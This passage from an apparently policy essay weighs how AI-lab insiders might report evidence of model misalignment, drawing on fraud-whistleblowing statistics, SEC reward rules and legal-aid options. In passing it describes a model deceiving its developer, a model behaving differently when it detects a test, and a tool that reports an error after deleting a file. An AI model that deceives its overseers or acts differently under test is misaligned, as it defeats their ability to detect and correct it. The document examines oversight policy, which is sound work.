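None of the five 2026 incidents examined earlier first became public through an employee, but the sample is too small to show whether AI employees expose incidents more or less often than employees expose fraud. If employees exposed 17% of AI incidents, the rate found in fraud, there would be a 39% chance that none of the five came out through an employee. The real chance is higher because the discoveries were not independent, as the Hugging Face disclosure led to several of the others.

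The main evidence on reports made inside a company is the 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch that AIWI cites in favour of internal channels. It used data from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. They compared companies that already had hotlines, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company introduces one.

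The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and 52% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the cases. The members chose which cases to describe, so the sample may not be typical. Most cases also involved theft from the employer, who would normally want to know about it.

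That last limitation makes the survey more relevant to the transcript. A model that deceives its developer is in some ways like a bookkeeper who steals from his firm, because the company may be a victim and has its own reasons to uncover the deception. If executives hide the evidence to protect a launch, the case is closer to the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, and the employee has more to fear.

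In either kind of fraud, an investigator can usually follow invoices and bank transfers and compare them with a law that defines the offence. The researcher has a transcript with several possible explanations and perhaps no broken law to point to. Her colleagues can run the model again, an advantage that fraud investigators don't have with last year's accounts. Unlike old invoices, though, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

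### Whether to pay insiders

Dyck and his colleagues found that rewards seemed to matter a great deal. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, but only 14% in industries where the Act seldom applied. They found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs in other ways, including how closely staff handle bills to the government, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

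An AI insider can have a lot to lose, as Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A reward might persuade someone in his position to report, and it would help people who can't afford months without pay. It could also help regulators, who often learn little beyond what a company discloses.

The SEC's reward system would fit AI safety badly, though. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but only if those penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not qualify. Without that threshold, the maximum penalty would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Reporting a danger that breaks no law would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

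Legislators could pay insiders a fixed sum once independent testers confirm the behaviour they reported. But models respond to prompts, so an insider hoping for a reward could write a test that almost guarantees the model will lie, then report the result. She might also wait for the behaviour to get worse, because a more serious incident would be worth more. An employee can also delay reporting an accounting fraud, but she can't so easily produce the evidence herself.

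Safety researchers are already paid to find evidence of misalignment. The SEC generally excludes compliance staff and internal auditors from whistleblower rewards for what they learn in their jobs, with some exceptions. If an AI law copied that rule, it could exclude the people most likely to see the evidence. If it didn't, some researchers might take their findings to the government before their colleagues could repeat a test. The SEC reduces this problem by letting an employee report internally first. If she contacts the agency within 120 days, it treats her report as made on the day she reported internally.

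Rewards therefore make most sense for misconduct such as lying to a regulator, where there are records to check and a penalty to share. For uncertain misalignment evidence, a fund that covered lost pay and legal costs would be better. A researcher who was only 20% sure could report without risking her savings, and she would have no reason to exaggerate her evidence.

### Legal and technical help

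A lawyer can tell the researcher which laws cover her before she does something she can't undo. Lawrence Lessig, the right-to-warn group's lawyer, first contacted Kokotajlo after reading about OpenAI's exit agreements. He said they would consider every legal option, including suing the company. AIWI helps other insiders find free legal advice.

Given the October dismissals, she might ask early on whether she has to unlock her personal phone for company investigators, whether she may keep notes about her report at home, and which messaging apps her employer allows. She should also ask what she can safely show the lawyer, since trade secret immunity may not cover disclosing a danger that breaks no law. A dated written report through an official channel would help her prove later what she said and who knew.

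She could put the technical question to an expert through AIWI's Third Opinion service: "How often does a file tool report an error after it has deleted the file, and how would I check?" The question reveals nothing about the model or the company, and a good answer could keep her from raising a false alarm. But the expert has only the facts she includes, and in a field this small an unusual detail could identify her.

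Asking a question carries some risk even when the secrets have been removed from it. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. Their contact still became part of a leak investigation.

Anthropic has given its staff clearer rules than OpenAI has about sharing information with METR. In October 2026 it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, and it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A researcher there could presumably show a transcript to a METR evaluator who has no stake in the launch date. OpenAI has also tried embedding METR and Redwood researchers, although METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Until OpenAI sets equally clear rules, an employee there should get written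 permission before discussing a transcript with METR, even if working with METR is her job.
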